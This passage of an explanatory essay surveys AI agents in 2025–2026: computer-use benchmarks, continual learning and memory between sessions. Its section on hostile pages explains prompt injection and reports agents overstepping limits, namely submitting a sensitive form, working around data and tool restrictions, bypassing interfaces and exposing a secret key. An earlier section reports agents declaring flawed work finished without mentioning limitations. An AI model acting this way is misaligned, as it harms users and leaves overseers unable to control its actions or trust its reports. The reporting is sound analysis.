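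Epoch also judged that about 10 percent of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent has to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, and the script accepts any smaller zoom level, even one too small to read. Other instructions are ambiguous. Epoch's two reviewers could not agree on whether "align the first textbox" meant moving the box or the text inside it. The OSWorld team kept changing the instructions after July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so some of the rise in scores may come from easier tasks. These problems could not plausibly account for a rise from 20 to 86 percent, but they do make a difference of a few points between two leading models very weak evidence that one is better, especially if errors in the test cause some of the remaining failures.

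### Longer jobs

In June 2026, the same team released a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim on an old-fashioned company website. It has to follow a guide, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user before submitting.

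The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. With partial credit for the roughly 27 checkpoints in each task, it scored 54.8 percent. Each attempt cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task. None of the models in the comparison finished a task that takes a person longer than about two and three-quarter hours.

Agents lost track of instructions, ignored messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Clicking was rarely a problem except in tasks with moving screens. On one booking site, a pop-up drifted across the page, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked. A person deals with this without thinking. Of the tasks that people could finish in under half an hour, only 11 percent were also easy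 for agents.

Later models did much better. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7 percent for full completion and 77.9 percent with partial credit. Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement over Opus 4.8 is real, but those changes are unlikely to explain all of a doubling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 72.6 percent, at roughly 40 minutes per task. This score also includes partial credit, and it comes from a subset of the tasks with simulated timing, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs the model can finish.

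By December 2026, the leading models scored close to the maximum on shorter office work. Artificial Analysis tested them on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots and could act only through the browser. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98 percent, again with partial credit. All the points Opus lost, and most of those the other two lost, were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line.

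By then, the best agents had made more progress on one of Karpathy's two complaints than on the other. They could work the mouse and keyboard well enough for ordinary office software, but they still sometimes misread what was in front of them. In the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely, reading errors caused between 48 and 100 percent of the lost points, depending on the model. The agents seldom detected these errors. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting that the work was done without mentioning any limitation.

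### From Operator to Astra

OpenAI's products followed a similar course. Operator, released in January 2025, worked in a web browser and needed frequent supervision. In July 2025, three months before Karpathy complained about computer use, OpenAI replaced it with ChatGPT agent, which no longer relied on the screen alone. It could control a browser as Operator did, but it also had the company's research tool and a terminal for running code.

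GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, and OpenAI called it "the world's best computer use model". In the announcement, OpenAI still gave filling out online forms as an example, as Kevin Weil had when promoting agents at Davos 20 months earlier. It also listed longer jobs, such as updating a company's customer records, testing a website and completing a US tax return. OpenAI was again describing its own product, though the independent office tests support the claim that Astra can operate ordinary software. They don't show that it can be trusted to complete a tax return unsupervised.

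### Can agents avoid the screen?

An agent that can do the same job by writing code may not need to be good at clicking. Artificial Analysis tested this by giving models the same office files and tools for running code, but no browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher without the browser. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90, and on a set of longer banking tasks, code cut the cost for two other models by roughly 80 to 90 percent. The objection is right for work on files the agent already has, and Karpathy listed more missing abilities than that work requires.

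But the result depends on having the files. The shop can give its agent a spreadsheet but not the payment company's database. Many suppliers, insurers and government offices have a website for people but no API that a small customer can use. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, said Astra is attractive because a business doesn't have to build a separate connection to every program before an agent can use it.

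Code is also a poor substitute for the screen when the result has to look right, as in video editing or mechanical design. It can damage even an ordinary document. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

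It's hard to say how much work needs the screen, but the benchmark Agents' Last Exam gives a rough indication. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as containing more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. XLANG Lab and collaborators report that 34 percent of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. An agent that worked only through code could still be very useful, but it would fall short of an employee if it couldn't log in to a supplier's website.

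### Hostile pages and unintended actions

An agent that browses the web also reads text by people who may want to misuse the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions on a page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The agent's model receives the user's request and the page in the same context window, and has to distinguish the instructions it should obey from those it shouldn't. Average success rates are a poor guide to this danger because an attacker can look for the rare page on which the agent fails and reuse it.

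Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor and much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse. That is encouraging, but the shop's owner can't work out from a comparison with an older model how often an attack would succeed.

Agents can also overstep when nobody is attacking them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, Claude worked around restrictions on data or on its own tools. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but cut off live web access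 for its internal evaluations.

A test that checks only the final result can miss this kind of behavior, or even reward it. OSWorld's original method would count a task as completed even if the agent got around a restriction to get the right data. XLANG Lab and collaborators examined the steps GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 took and found that the agents had bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. One agent successfully published a project's code but exposed a secret access key in the process.

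There are also signs of improvement on OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But this is one company's test, and the open web contains many situations that the test's designers won't have thought of. On a payment website, a single wrong click can send real money.

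## Continual learning: improving a model after it is deployed

Karpathy's list also included the lack of continual learning. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he told Patel. An employee who sends a refund to the wrong person will usually be more careful the next day, but an agent may repeat the mistake because its weights haven't changed.

Continual learning is a model's lasting improvement from experience after deployment. People who call it a missing capability mostly mean improvement that changes the model's weights. Suppose the accountant tells the shop's agent on Monday to record refunds in a separate column. The agent can follow the rule for the rest of the session because the instruction is in its context window. This is in-context learning, and it ends with the session. A program could also save the instruction in a file and load it on Tuesday, but the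 model would be unchanged. With continual learning in the stricter sense, the model's weights would have changed by Tuesday, and it would record refunds correctly without a reminder.

A model that keeps learning after it is deployed may still learn slowly. It could improve every night and still need to process 10,000 refunds to learn what a new employee learns from two. An employer would want an agent that learns from few examples and remembers what it has learned.

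### Patel's hundred hours

Patel made the case for continual learning before the autumn interviews. In a June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models to tidy his podcast transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks that involve only text, so they should have suited the models well. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at them and kept paying people to do the work.

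Patel minded the lack of improvement more than the score itself. He could keep changing a model's instructions, but he couldn't give it the kind of general feedback that had made his human editors so good. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestion would be better, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Even within a session, when Claude Code condensed its work into a summary, it would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

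He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has also never played. No set of instructions would be good enough. The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words. A note would be enough for the accountant's rule, which fits in one sentence, but probably no note could convey what makes a clip funny to one podcast's audience.

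Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that June, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but thought Patel was wrong about reinforcement learning. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could do the same. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. He also suspected that some further training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would solve Patel's podcast problems, though nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. The criticism is fair, because Patel describes changing instructions, not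 training a model of his own. His experience is good evidence of what a customer could do with AI in 2025 but weaker evidence of what the technology allowed.

Greenblatt also objected that continual learning often wasn't the main obstacle. Coding agents at the time fell short of what a person could do in three hours, and a person doesn't learn much about a job in three hours.

### Would a human-like learner need lessons in Excel?

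By December, AI companies were paying other firms to build environments that taught models to use a web browser or make financial models in a spreadsheet. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, without first rehearsing every program they might ever need. If models could not soon do this, Patel argued, AGI was not imminent.

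Patel illustrated the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed what makes workers valuable. He argued that no one is going to build a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

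This either-or is too strict, because a company that expects models to learn like people in 2029 still needs something to sell in 2026. It is also cheaper to teach a model to use spreadsheets once than to have a million copies learn separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but answered that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific skills. The spending suggests that AI companies did not expect models to learn like people within a year or two, but it is poor evidence about what they expected by 2030.

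Patel expected progress to be gradual. He guessed that some company would release a feature called continual learning in 2026 and that it would be a real step forward, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

### Karpathy's comparison with sleep

Karpathy told Patel that he builds up something like a context window of the day's events while he is awake. When he sleeps, the window disappears, and some process distills part of it into the weights of his brain. Language models have no such stage. Karpathy imagined one that would go over the day's events at length, generate practice material from them and train on it.

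The shop's agent might be trained overnight. A program would collect the day's sessions, including the accountant's rule and three refunds the agent recorded wrongly. A model would then write several hundred practice cases that apply the rule to different orders. A training program would adjust the agent's weights until it handles these cases, and check that it can still do everything it could do the day before. The next morning, the agent would start with an empty context window but still follow the rule.

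Karpathy thought each person might get a small set of weights of their own, perhaps a LoRA. The name stands for low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The shop could keep its own addition and share the rest of the model with every other customer.

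Patel suggested that continual learning might not need to be designed. In-context learning had emerged from pre-training unplanned, so continual learning might too, if companies rewarded models for remembering things across many sessions. Karpathy doubted this, because a model with an empty context window always restarts from the same place.

### The arithmetic of the two kinds of storage

Patel's comparison of storage in Llama 3's weights and in its context window gives a sense of how much compression the nightly step would involve. His figure for the weights follows if each one takes up 16 bits, the usual format:

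70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

For text in the context window, each of the model's 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes

That is about 2.6 million bits, which gives his ratio of about 35 million. The ratio compares storage space, and Patel overstated it by describing it as a difference in how much information the model takes in from each token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a single token can carry at most 17 bits. Nearly all of the 2.6 million bits are results the model computed from that token and the ones before it. Training text also repeats itself, so a famous fact gets much more than its share of the weights. The difference in what the model learns must therefore be far smaller than the ratio.

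The calculation is more useful for estimating memory use. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens of context take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. A LoRA needs about as much memory as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. If a system could pick out what mattered in a month of work and train it into a LoRA of that size, the shop would need very little memory to keep it.

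### Sutskever's 15-year-old

Sutskever went further than Karpathy by making continual learning part of what a superintelligence would be. He told Patel that by the usual standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager and very good student who doesn't know much yet. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

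This is almost the reverse of the definition of AGI that Karpathy used, a system that can already do any economically valuable task. Sutskever's student would not meet that definition on its first day but might some years later. Patel pointed out that copies of such a learner could do many different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. He said the combined model would in effect be superintelligent, even without further advances in software. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely to follow, though he wouldn't say how rapid.

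He described a goal but gave no method for reaching it. The shop's owner might also hesitate to let an apprentice learn about refunds by trial and error with customers' money.

### Why updating the weights is hard

A neural network stores what it has learned across many shared weights, so training it on a new task can damage old abilities, often suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the 1980s. After a night of training on refunds, the shop's agent might start putting coupons in the refund column too. People forget gradually, possibly because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training examples in with the new ones, but then every small lesson requires a lot of repetition.

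Karpathy was more worried about what the model would train on. A person reading a book argues with it, connects it to other things and talks about it with friends. A model could write similar reflections and train on them. Each would look fine on its own, but he said that a model asked to think about the same chapter ten times gives nearly the same answer each time. He suggested jokes as an easy test, because ChatGPT seems to tell only about three. A model that keeps training on its own narrow output gets worse, a problem known as model collapse. Developers can push a model toward more varied answers, but if they push too hard, it starts using rare words and producing its own language. Karpathy had not run these experiments himself, and he thought the problem was more tricky than fundamental.

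The system also has to choose what to keep, because some feedback is mistaken or malicious. Transformer notes that people could easily teach a model to be racist if it updated itself after every user comment. Other lessons go out of date. When a new accountant wants refunds back in the main column, an employee can quickly delete a note about the old rule, but nobody knows exactly which of a model's weights hold the old habit. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that existing methods still rely on people to prepare the model's data. To learn as people do, a system would have to collect training data from its own experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

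Continual learning also has a commercial problem, because AI companies replace their models every few months and changes to one model's weights don't carry over to the next. Mowshowitz asked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* what would happen to on-the-job learning "when the model resets every two months". A system could keep the original sessions and repeat the training on each new model, but somebody would have to pay for that each time.

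### Methods and results in 2025

Several research groups had partial solutions by the time of Karpathy's interview or soon after. In June 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it and trains on the result. Reinforcement learning then rewards the kinds of notes that lead to better answers later. The method is close to the nightly routine that Karpathy described four months later. When the passage was no longer in view, the model answered 47 percent of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But when it trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

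Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta developed a method called sparse memory fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. Their model had a large bank of memory slots, and training changed only the slots that new facts used much more than ordinary text did. Learning a set of new facts through ordinary training lowered the model's score on older questions by 89 percent. LoRA lowered it by 71 percent and the sparse method by 11 percent, although the model learned the new facts equally well. The difference is very large, but the test used a small model and simple facts, so it is weak evidence about skills.

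Google took a more ambitious approach and changed the network's design. Its Titans system, from December 2024, runs a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, arranges the network in layers that change at different speeds, so the fast layers can learn new things while the slow ones preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

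Liu told Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google's benchmarks did not test whether the model could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his work was enough to solve the problem.

Test-time training, which is sometimes grouped with these methods, adjusts a model's weights to a new example just before the model answers, without needing the correct answer. This helps when the example is unlike the training data, but an adjustment made for one question doesn't necessarily lead to lasting improvement. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that instead updates a model using feedback on its actions in deployment, and trains it again on earlier experiences to limit forgetting.

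### What changed in 2026

Some results from 2026 suggest that forgetting is a less serious problem than commonly thought. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) further trained six models on text that appeared only after their original training ended. Five of the six also got better at questions about the earlier period. At that scale, catastrophic forgetting of general abilities was not the method's main failure.

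Small, separate lessons are closer to what an employee learns in a week. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught Qwen3 models twenty facts one at a time, with each update applied to the weights changed by earlier ones. Models could easily recite a fact they had just learned, but had more trouble using it. Later updates could also stop a model from using an earlier fact. Even then, the model sometimes still assigned the correct answer a higher probability than it had before the lesson, so the fact had not always disappeared.

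The two results are compatible. A large body of new text contains a lot of ordinary language and background knowledge, so training on it probably refreshes what the model already knew, which training on a single fact about refunds doesn't do. An AI company can therefore update a model with a year of news more safely than a shop can teach it twenty store rules.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods on three kinds of change: new subjects, facts that go out of date, and long series of interactions. Compressing the context made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, but errors in the reward could mislead it. The researchers, from UC Berkeley and elsewhere, concluded that continual learning involves more than one ability, and that some changes require updating the model's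 weights while a program around the model can handle others.

Companies have another reason to avoid changing the weights. Customers and outside reviewers test and approve the specific weights a developer releases, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing those approvals is a greater burden than the computing. For models whose weights are stored in a rounded, 4-bit form, it proposes restricting learning to changes so small that the released file stays the same. But a model has to behave differently if it is to learn anything, so an unchanged file would give reviewers little assurance.

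### The case for doing without it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is essential. In February 2026 he told Patel that two existing methods "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. One is training on a very wide range of material, which already gives models broader knowledge than any person has. The other is in-context learning. He said a model can take in about a million words at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read.

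Amodei's best evidence was coding. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and unfamiliarity with the company's codebase was not a top complaint about Claude. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because the model can understand a codebase by reading it, while a new programmer might need six months.

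In late 2025, coding agents whose weights don't change after deployment became good enough to change Karpathy's mind about them. This is strong evidence that a model can do very useful work without continual learning when the important knowledge is written down. But much of what Patel's editors know has never been written down. Amodei answered that an AI could look through the history of edits, watch the old interviews and question the staff, but this was a prediction as of February 2026.

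The context window also has to get much longer. Patel asked about windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens, which he thought six months of learning might require, and said people report worse results with very long windows. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said that models do badly on long texts partly because they were trained on shorter ones. At Llama 3's memory use per token, 100 million tokens would take up about 33 terabytes for a single user, so a window that long would need much more compact storage.

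Amodei sells the products he was defending as sufficient, but people with less at stake agree with him. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people. He expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and better use of long contexts will make a plain version of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* disagrees, arguing that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume.

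Anthropic was not counting on doing without continual learning. Amodei said the company was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. According to Transformer, Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, which is hard to convert into a date but sounds like less than ten years.

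### Models in use at the end of 2026

The leading commercial models still don't learn from their users as they work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a company may collect feedback, train a new version on it, test that version and then release it, which keeps training separate from use. Releases have become frequent. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. Each new version may be better at bookkeeping in general, but it won't have learned how a particular shop's accountant wants refunds handled.

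In August 2026, Patel still wrote about continual learning as a future development. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* considers what would follow if it worked. One of his points helps explain why a shop can't just buy a model with its own weights. A data center runs a large model efficiently only when thousands of requests share the same weights. For DeepSeek V3, he put the optimal number at more than 2,400 simultaneous requests. Running a fully personal model for one person might be a hundred times less efficient. A large company could generate enough requests to justify its own version, and a LoRA avoids much of the problem because most of the weights remain shared.

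Customers can already pay for that limited kind of learning. Google lets businesses train LoRA additions to its Gemini models, though a person has to prepare the examples and start the training. Startups want to automate this process. Lin, who worked on the sparse memory method, later co-founded Engram, whose website describes its models as "always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Sequoia, an investment firm, was promoting Engram.

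Constant updates would also disrupt how companies and governments test AI, because a safety test applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test. The problem is mostly hypothetical for now, but Patel suggested inspecting AI companies every month or quarter instead of mainly before a release.

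## Memory that lasts between sessions

Karpathy complained that nobody can tell a model something and have it remember. One remedy is to change the weights, but a simpler one is for a program to store the information outside the model and put it back in the context window in a later session. Several companies sold this approach, called durable memory, by 2026. Saving a fact turned out to be much easier than getting an agent to use it at the right moment.

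### Following one customer's preference

Suppose a café buys paper cups from the online shop and asks in January for any refunds as store credit. In April the café changes hands, and the new owner asks for refunds to a card instead. If a box of cups arrives crushed in May, the shop's agent should refund the card.

The simplest method is to keep every conversation in the context window. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts the window of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1.05 million tokens, more than enough to hold *War and Peace*. Both of the café's messages would still be there in May, but the model would have to find them among many similar ones and act on the later one.

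In one OpenAI test, a long text contains eight very similar items, such as poems on the same topic, and the model must pick out a particular one, perhaps the fourth. GPT-5.5 was right 98.1 percent of the time in texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but only 83.1 percent at 64,000 to 128,000, according to CodingFleet. At 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra raised that to 96.3 percent in September 2026, OpenAI reports, so the best models now rarely lose an item just because the text is long. The test doesn't require a model to notice that one message overrides another.

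Many other models still did worse on longer inputs. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported that 18 models became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most models also made up more answers about things not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air did so 3 percent of the time at the shorter length and 12 percent at the longer one. An agent with this fault might invent a preference that the café's neighbor never expressed.

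Long windows are also expensive. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

When the window is nearly full, a program can have the model summarize the conversation, then start a new window containing only the task and the summary. Developers call this compaction. The café's preference survives only if the model includes it in the summary, and it may seem unimportant in January, when the model is working on another job. A later summary of that summary might keep "café wants store credit" but drop the date, which the agent would need to tell that the April message is newer.

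Within a single task, compaction does little harm. Belcak and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks of long tasks, including software repair and customer service, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the whole history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also describe a case where compaction must fail. If an agent tosses a coin repeatedly and later needs the result of one particular toss, a summary of fixed length will eventually have lost it. The café's preference is a bit like that toss, because nobody knows in advance that it will matter. The researchers propose keeping the full record somewhere the agent can search.

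OpenAI did roughly this in Codex. Astra can keep notes as it works and search earlier context windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI said it added this because a summary can omit why a fix failed, which is close to what had annoyed Patel about Claude Code.

An agent can remember things between sessions by saving notes in a file and reading them again later. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, does this in Slack, a workplace messaging program with separate channels for team conversations. An employee can tell Claude to remember an instruction for the channel, and Claude also saves some facts unprompted, such as team decisions. Anthropic describes the memory as "a curated note, not a transcript" and advises customers to keep entries short because long ones leave less room for others.

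If the café's new owner phones the shop in April and nobody tells Claude, the old note will still be there in May, looking as reliable as it did in January. Anthropic warns about stale entries and suggests a weekly review. The note may also be in the wrong channel. Claude can share notes from a public channel with the whole company, but notes it makes in a private channel stay there. If the sales team discussed the café in a private channel, Claude would not have the preference when somebody in another channel asked for the refund. Anyone in a channel can also change its notes, so people can easily correct mistakes or introduce them.

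The remaining method is to store full records and search them when needed. Some systems match words, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a search for "store credit" could find a message containing "put it on our account". Storage loses nothing, but the search might return the January message without the April one, or a message from another café with a similar name. The agent also has to decide to search, and a routine refund gives it little reason to suspect that this customer is different.

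### Memory benchmarks

LongMemEval, the best-known test of this kind of memory, consists of 500 questions about long chat histories. ContextStream reported a score of 96.8 percent in October 2026, and Mem0 reports 94.4 percent. Both companies sell memory systems and published their own results, and Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* acknowledges that independent results can differ widely. The larger problem is that each history in the standard version is only about 115,000 tokens, so it would easily fit in a leading model's context window. On BEAM, a test with longer histories, Mem0 scores 64.1 percent at a million tokens and 48.6 percent at ten million.

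Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) designed *LongMemEval-V2* to test for the kind of knowledge an experienced colleague has. They collected records of agents working on websites such as an online shop and an office help desk, then wrote 451 questions whose answers depend on how those sites behave. The larger version has about 500 records, or 115 million tokens, for each question. The best ordinary retrieval system averaged 48.5 percent. A system that saved the records as files and had a coding agent search them averaged 72.5 percent, but took about two minutes per question.

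The results varied a lot with the kind of knowledge. The middle column below shows the file-searching system's scores on the smaller version, which has 100 records. The last column shows the scores of a coding agent that received only the records containing the answer.

| Kind of knowledge | Agent searches 100 records | Agent receives the right records |
|---|---|---|
| What is on a page | 82% | 99% |
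| What an action changes | 72% | 95% |
| The steps of a common task | 73% | 82% |
| Recurring problems ("gotchas") | 48% | 52% |

When given the right records, the agent answered nearly every question about what was on a page but only 52 percent of those about recurring problems, so better search would not have helped much with the recurring problems. Those questions describe a colleague who is stuck and include a screenshot, so the agent has to recognize an old problem in a new situation. The 52 percent is a rough figure because, judging from the scores, there were only about 30 such questions, and the models were small.

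An agent can also answer questions about the past correctly and still act as if it had forgotten. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 701 tasks, each made of linked parts that the agent does in separate sessions. In one kind of task, the agent buys six products one at a time, and each has to suit the earlier purchases, as a stand has to fit a television. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its full history in the context window, got 79 percent of the individual purchases right but only 12 percent of the complete sets.

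Across all kinds of task, average success rates ranged from 9 to 20 percent, even though similar memory systems score nearly perfectly on recall tests. Adding a memory system to a model did not reliably work better than giving it the whole history. It helped with long web searches, where the history was too long for the model to use well. He and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to remember information and sometimes failed to use information that was available to them.

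No system completed a single group travel plan, but each plan involves 30 bookings per traveler with interlocking constraints, so a model with perfect memory might fail too. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and every type of memory scored between 2.6 and 4.0 percent, even with partial credit. Scores that low can't show which type of memory is better. MemoryArena is good evidence that recall scores exaggerate how useful a memory system is, but poor evidence about the leading agents of December 2026, which are far stronger than the models it tested.

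### The employee with a notebook

Suppose the shop hires someone who forgets everything about the job overnight but keeps an excellent notebook. Every morning she is as good at her profession as she was the day before, just as a model keeps what it learned in training, but she knows nothing about the shop until she reads the notebook.

She could do a lot of the work. Rules and preferences like the accountant's and the café's are easy to write down, and she could follow a case for weeks if she noted what had happened and who had to act next. Arca, a wealth-management firm, uses agents in much this way. According to Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*, Arca's tasks can take up to ten days and involve many handoffs. The agents contribute to a record for every client of what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible. A notebook may well be better than ordinary memory for this sort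 of work, since people forget clients too. Arca's human advisors still make the decisions and move the money.

Belcak and colleagues tested a more extreme version, in which the agent ran one command, updated a short note and started again with only the task and the note. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 70.0 percent with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4 to 82.4 percent. This is strong evidence that notes are enough memory for repairing a bug. It is weaker evidence about a six-month job, because the half-repaired code was still there after each action and also recorded the agent's progress, and the agent never needed anything from an earlier task.

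The employee would have more trouble deciding what to write down, because in January she can't tell which remarks will matter in May. She would also have to know when to check the notebook, whereas other people see the café's name and remember the new owner without trying. Reading all her notes each morning would solve this for a month or so, until the notebook became too long.

She also could not put some skills into words, as is true of much of what Patel's editors know. Someone who has opened thousands of returned parcels may see at a glance that a customer has sent back a different product. She could write "check the stitching", but that is only a small part of what the experienced person notices. Negotiating with a particular supplier is similar. People also get faster at a task they repeat, but on her hundredth day she would still be following the instructions like a beginner.

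A model's notebook can be more useful than a person's, because a model can learn from examples in its context window. The shop could save photographs of 200 returned products, each marked as genuine or swapped, and show them to the model whenever a parcel came in. Nobody would have to explain what to look for. The limit therefore depends less on what people can put into words than on whether the shop can record enough examples, and whether the model can learn from them each time as well as a person does from months of practice. The gotcha results are a reason for some caution, because the agent missed about half of those problems even though they were in the records.

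### Books written for other models

Later in the October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that language models have no culture and called this lack "one of the impediments". Patel had suggested that models automatically get the benefits of culture because they train on the same text and even on one another's output. Karpathy only partly agreed. He wanted something like a giant scratchpad that a model could edit as it worked, and asked why a model couldn't write a book for other models. He thought models weren't mature enough for this yet, and compared them to "savant kids" who remember everything but don't really know what they are doing.

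Claude Tag is a modest version of the scratchpad. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), everyone in a Slack channel shares one Claude, so one employee can continue a task that another started. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, told Fortune (2026) that those two Anthropic tools were "very single-player". When Claude saves a note for the whole company, it reads that note in every other channel, so the note can guide its work in thousands of other sessions. Since August, Claude has also used its memory to decide when to join a conversation uninvited. Anthropic reports in *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) that this made those decisions about 30 percent better.

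Skill files are closer to the book. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a monthly sales report, and any agent with access can load it when that task comes up. Anthropic similarly advises Claude Tag's customers to store longer playbooks where Claude can read them. But Anthropic means the documents a team would give a new employee, so most of these are books that people write and models read.

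Models can write useful instructions for one another, at least on a small scale. In one of Wu and colleagues' systems, a model reviewed past sessions and wrote notes on procedures and common problems for later use. On the larger version of their test, the system scored 57.0 percent with these notes and 49.9 percent without them. On the smaller version, the difference was less than a percentage point, perhaps because there was less history to condense.

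That falls short of a culture, in which people also argue with what they read and drop what turns out to be wrong. Claude Tag relies on employees to do much of this. If Claude wrongly records that every café wants store credit and shares the note, it will repeat the mistake in every channel until somebody notices. The notes also stay within one company's workspace. The company's customers would surely want that, but it means another company's agent has to learn the same lesson for itself.

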